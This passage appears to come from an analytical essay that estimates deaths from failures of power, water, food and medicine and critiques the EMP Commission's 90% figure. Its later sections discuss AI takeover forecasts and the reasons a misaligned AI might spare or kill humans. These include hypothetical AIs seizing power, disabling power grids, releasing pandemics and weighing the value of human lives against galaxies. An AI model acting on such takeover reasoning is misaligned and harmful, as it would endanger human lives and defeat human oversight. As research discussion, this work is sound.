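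Ukraine and Tigray ran short of insulin within a year of each other, with very different results. About half of Ukraine's pharmacies closed early in the war, and around 200,000 people needed daily insulin injections. Drug companies and charities donated insulin, and supermarket chains, postal workers and volunteers delivered it. Boulton and colleagues report that supply later returned to pre-war levels.

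In Tigray, 6,726 people with type 1 diabetes received regular hospital care before the war. Insulin ran out by July 2021, and the government sent limited supplies only after the International Diabetes Federation publicised the crisis in January 2022. Boulton and colleagues describe many deaths, especially among children, but give no count. Patients had also stopped reaching clinics before the insulin ran out. *War and Health Care Services Utilization for Chronic Diseases* found that during the war, the number of patients with chronic diseases using health services fell to 21% of its prewar level.

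Partial shortages also cause severe illness. Among people with diabetes who attended clinics in Gaza during the war, 41% had missed insulin doses because of shortages and 9% had developed ketoacidosis that needed emergency care, according to *Continuity of Chronic Disease Care in Gaza*. These figures leave out people who could not reach a clinic, who were probably at greater risk.

### Transplant, heart, HIV and tuberculosis medicines

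People who take tablets usually have a larger stock and more time. The ranges in the table mainly reflect differences in how much a pharmacy or clinic hands out at once.

| Medicines | People who rely on them | Usual stock at home | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-rejection drugs | About 1 million with a transplanted kidney, plus people with other organs | 1 to 3 months | The body often attacks the organ within weeks or months. Kidney patients then need dialysis, and heart patients usually die |
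| Heart and blood pressure drugs | Hundreds of millions | 1 to 3 months | Stopping some drugs suddenly can cause a heart attack within days or weeks. For most people the risk rises over months and years |
| HIV drugs | 32.1 million | 1 to 6 months | The virus usually rebounds within a month. Serious infections follow over months or years |
| Tuberculosis drugs | About 8 million start a course each year | Up to a month | About half of untreated patients eventually die, and many infect others first |

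The HIV total is for 2025 and comes from UNAIDS (2026), the UN programme on the disease. The best evidence on stopping treatment is the SMART trial, published in 2006, which assigned 5,472 people to either continuous treatment or planned breaks. Those who took breaks were 2.6 times as likely to die or develop a serious infection linked to HIV. They restarted treatment when their immune cell count fell below a set level, so losing the drugs permanently would be more dangerous.

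UNAIDS counted 570,000 AIDS-related deaths in 2025. In 2004, when few people in poor countries had treatment, about two million died. Deaths could return to that level if the drugs disappeared, but probably over several years, because most people now on treatment have had time to rebuild their immune systems.

Heart disease could kill many more people than kidney failure even though its patients have more time. Abukmail, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime*, estimated how many people in Gaza would die because treatment for heart disease, stroke, type 1 diabetes, kidney failure and three cancers had become harder to get. In simplified form, their method is:

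excess deaths ≈ patients × fall in the share treated × (risk of death if untreated − risk if treated)

For example, if the share of 1,000 patients receiving treatment falls from 95% to 45%, and going untreated raises the risk of death by ten percentage points, 50 more people die. The full model also tracks how long each patient has been ill and adds the immediate risk from a heart attack or stroke.

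The model projected 3,959 excess deaths over the first ten months of the war if conditions stayed as they were in early 2024. About 3,200 were from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed or blocked arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. Abukmail and colleagues attribute these deaths mainly to the lack of clot-dissolving drugs and of specialists who can reopen an artery. Type 1 diabetes accounted for 218 deaths and kidney failure for 100.

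The total may be too high. Adding the team's projections for infections and childbirth brings it to 10,056 deaths, but a household survey suggests about 5,700 from causes other than war injuries in the same period. However, the kidney estimate looks too low, because the number of people on dialysis fell by 471 in just over a year. The model also leaves out type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease, and it assumes that war worsened illness only by interrupting treatment. That is reasonable for a few months but less so for a collapse lasting years, when untreated high blood pressure would cause many new strokes and heart attacks.

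### Surgery, childbirth and infections

Health services also protect people who are well today but will need help later. Someone with appendicitis may need an operation within a day or two, and a woman who bleeds heavily after giving birth can die within two hours. Hospitals need trained staff, anaesthetics, clean instruments and often blood to treat these emergencies.

*Lived experience of healthcare providers amidst war and siege* draws on interviews with staff at Ayder Hospital in Tigray. They described patients dying of conditions they would normally have survived, because the hospital lacked antibiotics, anaesthetics, oxygen and oxytocin, a drug that makes the womb contract and limits bleeding. Interviews can't show how many died this way, but they show that doctors could not save some patients without these supplies.

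Some 130 million women give birth each year, and about 260,000 died of pregnancy-related causes in 2023. If the risk of death rose to 1% per birth, close to that in Sweden in the 1750s, about 1.3 million would die each year. The toll would be lower because many births would still go well with a skilled midwife, soap and clean water, and because fewer women would probably give birth during a famine.

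Losing antibiotics would make pneumonia, infected wounds and blood poisoning much more dangerous, often within days. Losing vaccines would cause harm more slowly. One person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune, so about 93% of people must be immune to stop it spreading. In a country where 95% are immune and births each year equal about 1.6% of the population, immunity could fall below that threshold in a year or two without vaccination, and much sooner in places with many unvaccinated children.

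People who leave cities to look for food and water would speed up these epidemics by gathering in crowded camps, where each infected person meets more people and one dirty water source can infect thousands. Hunger weakens the immune system and damages the gut, so the same infection kills a larger share of those who catch it. Diarrhoea then makes food harder to absorb, which weakens children further. If laboratories and phones have stopped working, health workers may learn of an outbreak only after it has spread.

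In 1994, 500,000 to 800,000 Rwandan refugees crossed into the area around Goma, in what was then Zaire. Almost 50,000 died in the first month, mostly of cholera and dysentery. At the peak, 20 to 35 of every 10,000 refugees died each day. Relief agencies trucked in clean water, treated dehydration and vaccinated children against measles, and by the second month the daily death rate had fallen to 5 to 8 per 10,000.

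## How many people would die, and how quickly

The losses of power, water, food and medicine kill different people at different speeds. A rough total therefore comes from dividing a population into groups and adding up the deaths in each. If services stop on day 0 and return on day R, then

deaths by day R = N₁ × F₁(R) + N₂ × F₂(R) + …

Here N is the number of people in a group, and F(R) is the share of that group whose survival window is shorter than R. If a country has 44,000 dialysis patients and a quarter of them would die within a week without treatment, a one-week failure would kill 11,000.

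### A worked example

The table below applies the formula to an imaginary country of 100 million people that is fairly rich and mostly urban. Electricity, piped water, fuel, and deliveries of food and medicine all stop on the same day. Nobody sends help from outside, and everything later comes back at the same time. The example is not a forecast, and several inputs are guesses.

| Group | People | Die within a week | Die within three months | Die within a year |
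|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot breathe without a ventilator | 10,000 | 90% (9,000) | 100% (10,000) | 100% (10,000) |
| On dialysis | 44,000 | 25% (11,000) | 98% (43,000) | 100% (44,000) |
| Have type 1 diabetes | 115,000 | 2% (2,000) | 85% (98,000) | 99% (114,000) |
| Will need emergency care at some point in the year | 4 million | 0.3% (12,000) | 4% (160,000) | 15% (600,000) |
| Take tablets for heart disease, HIV and other long-term conditions | 15 million | 0 | 0.1% (15,000) | 1.5% (225,000) |
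| Are 80 or older | 3 million | 0.05% (2,000) | 1% (30,000) | 5% (150,000) |
| Depend on piped water | 60 million | 0.01% (6,000) | 0.5% (300,000) | 2% (1.2 million) |
| Depend on food that arrives by truck | 60 million | 0 | 10% (6 million) | 30% (18 million) |
| **Total** | | **42,000** | **6.7 million** | **20.3 million** |

The numbers of people with kidney failure and type 1 diabetes match worldwide rates, and the other group sizes are assumed round numbers. The shares for dialysis assume that clinics can run on stored diesel for about three days. The shares for diabetes assume that most people have two or three weeks of insulin at home and that some can make it last longer.

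The emergency group includes everyone who will have a difficult birth, a burst appendix, severe pneumonia or a similar emergency during the year. Their survival window includes the time before they fall ill, so few of them die in the first week. The example assumes that 15% of them would die without a hospital but survive with one.

Past outbreaks from dirty water have killed anywhere from less than 0.01% of people in Yemen in 2017 to between 6% and 10% of the refugees around Goma in a single month. The table's figure of 2% falls between these.

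The example assumes that nine out of ten people who depend on trucks for food find enough to live past three months, and that seven out of ten live through the year. These shares are its weakest inputs. Someone who eats food stored at home for two weeks and then gets nothing would die about two months later, around day 74.

The assumed share of people who starve affects the total far more than any other assumption, because hunger causes 18 million of the 20.3 million deaths in the one-year case. If 5% of the people who depend on trucks starved within the year, the total would fall to 5.3 million. If 60% starved, it would rise to 38.3 million. Raising the share who die from dirty water from 2% to 8% would add 3.6 million deaths, and doubling the number of dialysis patients would add 44,000.

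Of the 42,000 deaths that a one-week failure would cause, 32,000 would come from the loss of ventilators, dialysis and emergency care, and few from lack of food. Diesel for hospitals would therefore save more people than anything else. Even this short failure would more than triple the week's deaths, which are normally about 17,000 in a country of this size.

The death toll would climb by thousands a day for about two months, then by far more once people with no food began to die in large numbers. Getting trucks moving by day 60 instead of day 90 would save most of the six million who starve in the three-month case. Some starving people would still die after food arrived, because suddenly eating a lot can cause a fatal imbalance of salts in their blood.

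Excluding deaths from hunger, the three-month total is about 660,000, or 6.6 deaths per thousand people. That is roughly seven times Puerto Rico's death toll per person in the six months after Hurricane Maria. No one has measured how much higher the toll would be in a country without outside help.

### Why the total could be too low

The formula treats each group separately, but many people belong to several. The table counts a diabetic on dialysis twice, which makes the total slightly too high. The formula also ignores how dangers combine, which makes the total too low by a larger amount. A child who could survive hunger or dysentery alone may die from the two together. If hunger tripled the share of people who died from dirty water, the one-year total would rise by 2.4 million.

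Safe water and insulin would come back later than electricity. If the outage had spanned the harvest, people would continue to starve after the power returned. A more careful calculation would therefore give each service its own restoration time.

Disorder could also spread. If drivers fear being robbed, grain stays in the silo even when there is diesel to move it. Police and nurses may leave their posts to guard their own families. People usually help one another after floods and earthquakes, but those disasters rarely leave a whole country hungry for months. The table does not include deaths from violence.

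### Why the total could be too high

Rationing would stretch supplies. The volunteers in the Minnesota experiment survived on about three quarters of the ration that aid agencies plan for. Food for 45 million people at the full ration could therefore keep 60 million alive for several months, though they would be weak and vulnerable to infection. Clinics can also ration treatment, as the hospital in Tigray did with dialysis.

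People would also move towards food. If 15 million of the 60 million city dwellers reached farming districts with grain to spare, and 30% of those who stayed still starved, 4.5 million fewer people would die of hunger in a year. But some of those who left would die on the road or in crowded camps, and villages might turn others away.

Local food production takes longer to help. Potatoes need about three months to grow, so a garden planted in the first week would do little for someone who ran out of food on day 14. Over a full year, gardens and fishing could save many people.

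### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known estimate for a long national blackout is that it would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. It comes from hearings about the US EMP Commission, a panel Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse attacks.

The idea behind the claim predates the number. In a 2004 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S.* (2005), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett recalled a conversation he had several years earlier with Lowell Wood, a physicist who later joined the Commission. Wood had compared such an attack to a time machine that would send the country back a century. Bartlett objected that the technology of a century ago could not support today's population. Wood replied that the population would shrink to the size that technology could support.

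The 90% figure appears in the record of a July 2008 hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Bartlett had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, a novel in which a single missile destroys the country's infrastructure. A year after the strike, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are alive in New York City. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired the Commission, whether this was realistic.

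Graham answered that the Commission thought the figure was "in the correct range". Graham added that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million, most of whom did not provide their own food. Graham estimated that about 30 million people, or 10%, could survive in a basically rural economy like the one the United States once had. The answer included no model of food, water or disease.

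The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes Wood giving a less exact figure for the Commission's own estimate. If the power stayed off for more than a year, deaths would run into "the tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". Wood then added that most Americans would die. These tolls are quite different, since 50 million people was about a sixth of the population at the time.

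Later witnesses repeated the 90% figure with less explanation, and a number that Bartlett had taken from a novel began to sound like the result of a study. Pry (2014), who had been the Commission's executive director, told a House subcommittee that either a nuclear pulse or a severe solar storm could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two thirds and 90%, and credited the Commission's 2008 report.

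Graham's reasoning has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on the year chosen. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but 50 million in 1880 and 76 million in 1900, so Wood's comparison with a century ago would leave around a quarter of the population alive, not a tenth. Second, none of these figures was the most people the country could feed, since it was exporting wheat in the 1880s.

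Modern farms would also produce more than nineteenth-century ones, even without industry. The United States harvests over 500 million tonnes of maize, wheat and soybeans a year, which contain more than six times the calories its people need. If yields fell by 48%, as Moersdorf and colleagues predict for North America, the harvest would still contain more than three times what people need. Farms could not reach that level if nobody brought in the crop, and Wood's warning included a missed harvest. But a famine as large as the one in the novel would have to come mostly from food not reaching people rather than from low yields.

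Blouin and colleagues' model of a year-long American crisis also suggests that fewer than 90 per cent of people would die, since the remaining food could feed far more than a tenth of the population. However, a total blackout would be worse than the partial one they modelled. Tens of millions of deaths seems a reasonable estimate for a year without power or outside help. Ninety per cent could die if distribution, water and public order all failed almost completely, but nobody in these hearings produced a calculation that supports that figure.

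### Estimates for an AI takeover

Forecasts for AI takeover are based on people's judgement about what AIs would do, not on counts of patients or grain, and some include no death toll. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He wrote that "most people could die" if people lost control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

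In September 2025 notes from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects about 50% of living people to die if an AI takeover happens, and puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

Industrial expansion contributes most to the expected deaths. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that it kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone, for an average toll of about 30%. These odds depend on whether AIs would have some small motive to keep people alive. An active wish among AIs to kill people adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

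The seizure of power itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, in the cases where industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks the true share could be a majority or almost no one. Combining all three causes gives roughly a 25% chance of extinction and an average toll of 35% in the other 75% of cases:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt's 25% for the seizure of power includes deliberate killing, such as an AI releasing a pandemic to weaken its opponents, and deaths in failed takeover attempts. Greenblatt does not say how many of the deaths, if any, come from the loss of electricity, water, food or medicine, so the figure is neither an estimate of those deaths nor an upper limit on them. No published forecast gives them separately. The worked example's one-year toll of 20% is close to Greenblatt's figure only because of the shares chosen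 for hunger.

Greenblatt also defines death and extinction more broadly than usual. Death includes changing someone so much against their will that they become a very different person, and extinction counts even if it takes up to 300 years. Greenblatt has since said that most of the deaths would probably come within a few years of takeover, and that full extinction could take much longer.

Readers of the Redwood Research notes argued that the seizure of power would kill more people. They reasoned that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and that killing most people would remove those threats. One reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war and rebuild with robots. Greenblatt replied that even a large nuclear war would probably kill less than 25% of people, and that the first exchange would probably kill under a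 billion.

Greenblatt also pointed to human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. Critics answered that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI might not. Greenblatt responded that mass killing can provoke a stronger reaction, so an AI able to gain control gradually might do better without it. Coups are weak evidence in any case, because their leaders could rarely have survived without the workers who ran the country.

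In a later comment, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, from 25% to perhaps 35%. Greenblatt put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%, and attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what should count as extinction. Greenblatt didn't give a revised average, but the same arithmetic with the new figures gives roughly 55%.

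### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, who writes about AI research, published a reply to Greenblatt in 2026 arguing that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence either causes extinction or leaves a tiny number of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

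These figures seem inconsistent at first, because a 29% chance of near-extinction cannot produce an average toll of 89%. They fit together if the 63% covers futures in which no takeover happens. A takeover then has a probability of 37%, and if the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, the expected toll given a takeover is:

(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

On this reading, Levin expects 78% of takeovers to end in extinction or close to it, and the other 22% to kill an intermediate share of people. The outcomes with few deaths are mostly futures in which people keep control. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at only about 25%, so the two disagree more than they appear to from the gap between 50% and 89%.

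Levin's main argument about infrastructure is that damage to complex systems stays hidden until they can no longer compensate for it. During a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low. If the hospitals overflow and the factories close, the death rate can jump more than tenfold. Levin counts power grids and supply chains among the defences that would either help people defeat a hostile AI early or fail and leave them exposed.

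Graham explained "graceful degradation" to the House Armed Services Committee as the goal of building a grid that could go down without lasting damage and come back within the time people can manage without it. In the 2003 blackout, protective switches disconnected equipment before it broke, so operators restored power within two days. An electromagnetic pulse could destroy those switches and then the transformers they protect, making the same kind of blackout last for months.

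Levin offers three other reasons to expect that either very few people or nearly everyone would die. People would fight back if AIs started boiling the oceans, and would either stop the AIs early or give them a reason to exterminate everyone. An AI powerful enough to kill half of humanity could probably kill the rest, just as most air accidents kill nobody and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. And a rogue AI might act irrationally, so it might not consider how few resources it would need to keep people alive.

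### What the food models imply for a sudden collapse

In the food models, supply can hold up while stocks last and then fall quickly, which supports part of Levin's argument. Similarly, in the worked example, the death toll stays below 1% of the population for two months, and most deaths come after that. A government or an AI that judged the danger by counting early deaths would act too late.

In these models, the world would grow more than half its usual harvest even without fuel and fertiliser. If that food were distributed very unequally, billions could die, but a large part of humanity would still have enough to eat.

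The threshold is also less sharp because people would reach the point where hunger or illness kills them at different times. A farmer with a full barn would reach it much later than someone in a tenth-floor flat, and a failure of services would affect a village with a hand pump very differently from a city with electric waterworks. Past disasters have often killed an intermediate share of the population. The Irish famine of the 1840s killed about one person in eight, and the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe.

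Health care has failed gradually in some wars too. Staff in Tigray rationed dialysis, and about half of their patients died in a year. If treatment had stopped, nearly all of them would have died within weeks.

These models leave out the hostile AI central to Levin's argument, so nobody in them keeps attacking farms or blocking repairs. Their estimates also assume that people stay organised enough to plant, harvest and trade. Jehn thinks a complete blackout might instead cause society to collapse completely, which would bring the death toll closer to Levin's extreme. If an AI were indifferent rather than hostile, and the grid failed because of fighting or neglect, an intermediate toll would be more likely than Levin's figures suggest.

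An intermediate death toll might not be final. People who survived a year of hunger would still share the planet with AIs that might want its land and energy, and the AIs' industrial expansion could kill them later. The toll could stay intermediate only if the AIs chose to spare the survivors or lacked the power to expand.

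## Why an AI might preserve people, and what it would give up to do so

Researchers have suggested four reasons an AI might keep people alive even if it no longer needed human workers. It might care about people a little, expect to trade with aliens who care about them, take part in acausal trade, or suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers reward it for sparing humans. Once the AI was secure, even a weak motive could be enough, because sparing everyone would probably take well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. During the takeover, when many of the power cuts and shortages would begin, it could have to give up millions of times more to spare everyone.

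### Four possible motives

The simplest motive would be some care for people. Companies train language models on huge amounts of human writing and then to be helpful, which might leave some care for people even in an AI that later turned against its developers. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who works with Yudkowsky, doubts this in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He thinks that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of making AI share human goals.

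Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Soares's post. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and sees many ways an AI could care a little about the civilisation that created it. Humans give a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for the whole species, to all sorts of causes. They protect landscapes they will never visit and respect gods they don't believe in. Another commenter suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone.

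The second motive is trade with aliens. An AI that spread through space might eventually meet other civilisations, and some might pay it for having kept humans alive, even if most were indifferent. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens. However, the AI would have to wait a long time to trade. If expanding civilisations were common, one would probably have reached Earth already, so the nearest are likely to be at least 100 million light years away. Even if both sides travelled at almost the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet.

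Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose that humans keep control of AI in one world and lose it in another. The humans who kept control could use a few of their planets for whatever the AI in the other world wants, but only if they predict that it spared the humans there. The AI could spare them because it predicts this policy. Both sides would then get something they value more than what they give up. The other world might be a distant part of the universe, or another branch if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Greenblatt thinks that a tiny fraction of such parties would be enough to make sparing people worthwhile if they devoted a reasonable share of their resources to it, although the AI would also have to care about deals of this kind.

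An AI that cared only about the direct results of its own actions would ignore that offer. The simulation argument for sparing humans could still persuade it, because the AI might be in a simulation, and its own actions could earn it a reward from the people running the simulation.

Ordinary trade is a much weaker reason for an AI to preserve people. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this doesn't make the weaker side's work worth more than the land and sunlight that side uses. When cars replaced horses, many owners sent their horses to slaughter because the animals' work was worth less than their hay.

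### A proposal to reward AIs in simulations

The most detailed version of the simulation argument comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. David Matolcsi proposes that a civilisation that succeeds in building safe superintelligence should later do the following:

1. It spreads to many galaxies and sets aside a small part of its resources.
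2. It simulates large numbers of societies that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail that a young AI inside can't tell the simulation from reality.
3. In some of these simulations an AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.
4. The AI earns a reward if it stabilises the world, prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, and changes its own code so that humans can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.
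5. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI 10 planets in the real universe. If it harmed people or tested the simulation first, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

An AI that took over the real world would not know that it was in the real world. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a probability p that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humanity gains it 10 planets if it is simulated and costs it one planet, Earth, if it is not. It does better by sparing humanity if

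10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks the probability would be far higher, because a civilisation with many galaxies could run more simulated takeovers than there are real ones. If the AI had reason to think that such civilisations were rare, the simulators could make up for it by running more simulations or paying more.

Matolcsi calls the figure of 10 planets made up, but the other terms show what someone offering this kind of deal might want. The reward shrinks in proportion to the number of people the AI kills during the takeover. If some human population survives permanently and in freedom, the AI still gets 2 planets. It also gets 2 if it copies everyone's brains into computers before killing them physically and runs the copies in a virtual world, as long as the copies are conscious in much the same way. An AI that also improves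 life on Earth without its inhabitants objecting can earn another 10.

An AI that wanted only to keep running might accept much worse terms, because it would gain little from one more planet but face a serious risk of simulators switching it off. Matolcsi would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it merely left humans alone, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily.

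Under the proposal, a civilisation in a world where humans succeeded would give up 10 planets to save one in a world where they failed. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who only wants to maximise total happiness, but supports it anyway out of an ordinary wish that friends and their children should not die.

### The cost of sparing people after a takeover

Earth is a tiny part of what a spacefaring AI could use, so it would lose almost nothing by giving up the planet. It would lose more from delay, because keeping Earth habitable would require it to build factories there more slowly or move its heavy industry elsewhere, such as to Mars. Greenblatt expects this to delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano also thinks a month is a better guess than a year.

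Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, some galaxies that a spacecraft could reach if it left today will be out of reach next year, even if it travelled at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach now, and that each year of delay puts about three more of them permanently out of reach. He gives the proportional loss as about one part in 5 billion a year. Scaling that figure gives the loss for other delays.

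| Delay | Galaxies lost | Share of everything within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A quarter of one | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 15 | 1 part in 1 billion |

An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity could therefore wait five years, while one willing to give up a trillionth could wait less than two days. Ord's proportions hardly change for spacecraft travelling at anything from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, but they depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

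Competition with aliens could make the AI lose more by delaying, because each year it waited, its neighbours would claim space that it could have had. Matolcsi puts this loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year, assuming that the nearest expanding civilisation is at least 100 million light years away. With such neighbours in every direction, simple geometry suggests a loss closer to three parts in 100 million. Matolcsi thinks enough people would want to save their families to fund compensation of one part in 10 million, which would cover either loss.

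The loss from the delay may be even smaller than these figures. Before sending probes to distant galaxies, a careful AI would want to be sure that its copies would keep obeying it, and might spend years on that problem. Matolcsi points out that the AI could keep Earth habitable during those years without any further delay.

An AI would also give up little sunlight by preserving people. Some engineers imagine a shell of solar collectors around the Sun that would capture all its light. Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a gap in the shell for Earth would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, which is far too little to matter to an AI with billions of galaxies. He adds that eight billion human bodies run on only about 800 gigawatts in total, although growing and delivering their food takes much more.

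Soares warns that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. The sums above leave out that risk. Soares thinks it would be easier for an AI to kill everyone than to watch them all forever. A reader replied that an AI with a huge robotic industry could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That seems right for an AI that has already expanded into space, but an AI in its first weeks of power would have far fewer guards available.

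### When a cheap price is still too high

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI with a small motive to preserve people might let them die anyway. It might be so impatient that a month's delay felt like a large loss. It might never get round to helping, much as people and organisations often neglect easy tasks that are very low priorities. Or it might be in a race with other AIs.

An AI could have to give up far more to protect people if it is racing another AI. Suppose two AIs each own half of the world's industry, and each can double its industry every month. If both wait a month to protect people, each still gets half of the galaxies they can reach, and the delay loses them only one part in 60 billion of the total. If only one waits, its rival becomes twice as large. If they then divide the galaxies in proportion to size, the AI that waited gets a third instead of half. If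 they agreed to slow down together, they could protect people while giving up almost nothing, but they would have to trust each other to keep the agreement. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to preserve people, and about a 20% chance that, for reasons like these, the motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a chance of roughly 70% that the motive would protect people from industrial expansion. These probabilities apply only to AIs that already have control.

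### The higher price during a takeover

Protecting people before an AI has control could reduce its chance of ever getting control, which could be a far greater loss to it than a month's delay. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt wrote that persuading an AI to change its takeover plan would take much more than the one part in 10 million that might be enough later.

An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose an AI would have a 90% chance of winning if it attacked a country's whole power grid. Sparing the lines that feed hospitals and waterworks would lower that chance to 89%, because the country's army could use some of that power too. Let everything within the AI's reach be worth 1 to it, defeat be worth 0, and saving the people who depend on those lines be worth v.

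- Attack the whole grid: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- Spare the hospitals and waterworks: 0.89 × (1 + v)

The second plan is better only if v is more than about 0.011, so the AI would have to value those people at more than about 1.1% of everything it could ever have. An AI that valued them at a billionth would have to value them roughly 11 million times more to choose that plan. It would accept a drop in its chance of winning of at most about one ten-millionth of a percentage point to preserve them.

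Even a much stronger motive might not be enough. Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would value human survival at more than a thousandth of their resources. An AI at that threshold would accept a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is still too little to protect the hospitals in this example. Outside parties would also struggle to make up the difference, because they would have to offer an AI about 200 million galaxies to compensate it for a loss of one percentage point.

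Matolcsi accepts that the promise of a few planets might stop an AI from bombing Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would not stop it from using nuclear weapons on the United States if that made victory more likely. By the same reasoning, the promise would not stop the AI from disabling a power grid that its enemies were using. The AI could restore the grid with few resources once they had lost, but that would be too late for people who could survive only a short time without power.

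An AI could sometimes protect people without reducing its chance of victory. Many services have no military importance, so attacking them would gain the AI nothing. An AI might also take power slowly. Ord points out that a civilisation should be willing to wait a year before setting out if that improves its chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. An AI that reasoned this way could wait until it could take control without a fight, if no rival was likely to act first. But it would also let a city starve for an equally tiny improvement in its chances, unless it had a stronger motive to protect the people there.

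How much an AI would give up by preserving people depends on how much more powerful it is than its opponents. Christiano thinks a weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down. A very powerful AI could take over while keeping the electricity on, and preserving people could take less than a trillionth of its resources and carry less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from them.

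### Whether a slight preference is enough

Even if keeping humans alive took only a tiny share of an AI's resources, the AI would do it only if it wanted them alive. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to about $77 of Arnault's $170 billion fortune, yet Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep humans alive could easily do so. He is responding to people who think the size of the solar system would protect humanity even if AIs didn't care about people at all.

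A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised the harder objection that even an AI that cared a little about humans might give up nothing to preserve them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans in it and still always choose the extra galaxy. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, which could provide a great deal of whatever the AI wants more.

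Greenblatt replied that this describes a weaker motive than the one in the notes. By a small motive, Greenblatt means that the AI cares enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it has to choose. A month's delay would mean losing about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars. Two AIs could both care about humans a little and still respond differently to that loss. One that valued humanity as much as one star would refuse to wait, while one that valued humanity as much as 20 galaxies would agree.

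Greenblatt and the reader disagree about which of these AIs developers are more likely to create. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to treat humans differently from other matter. But humans often follow other principles. Greenblatt thinks even people who try to do the most good overall would mostly refuse to kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this restraint was natural for humans but a poor fit for AIs trained by trial and error to score as highly as possible.

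Nobody can test this yet, because no AI has galaxies' worth of resources to give away. The objection seems strongest against an AI with a single goal that it can always pursue further, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It is weaker against an AI with many goals, some of which it can fully satisfy. For example, an AI that wanted to prove a set of theorems would have resources left over once it finished.

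Small motives can also lead an AI to harm people. The same reader suggested that an AI might faintly wish to make Earth more beautiful, fill it with other intelligent life or restore its ecosystems, and might remove the humans to do so. Greenblatt answered that an AI could do these things and still keep people alive using few resources. Those people might then have to live somewhere else.

### Whether anyone would pay for humans

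The motives that rely on outside rewards apply only if someone is willing and able to provide them, and Soares doubts that there would be enough such parties. Simulators might reward an AI for many things other than sparing humans, such as achieving its own goals as well as possible or building giant gold obelisks. If an AI thought it equally likely that simulators would give it 10 planets for sparing humans and 10 planets for expanding as fast as it could, the two offers would cancel out and it would do what it already wanted to do.

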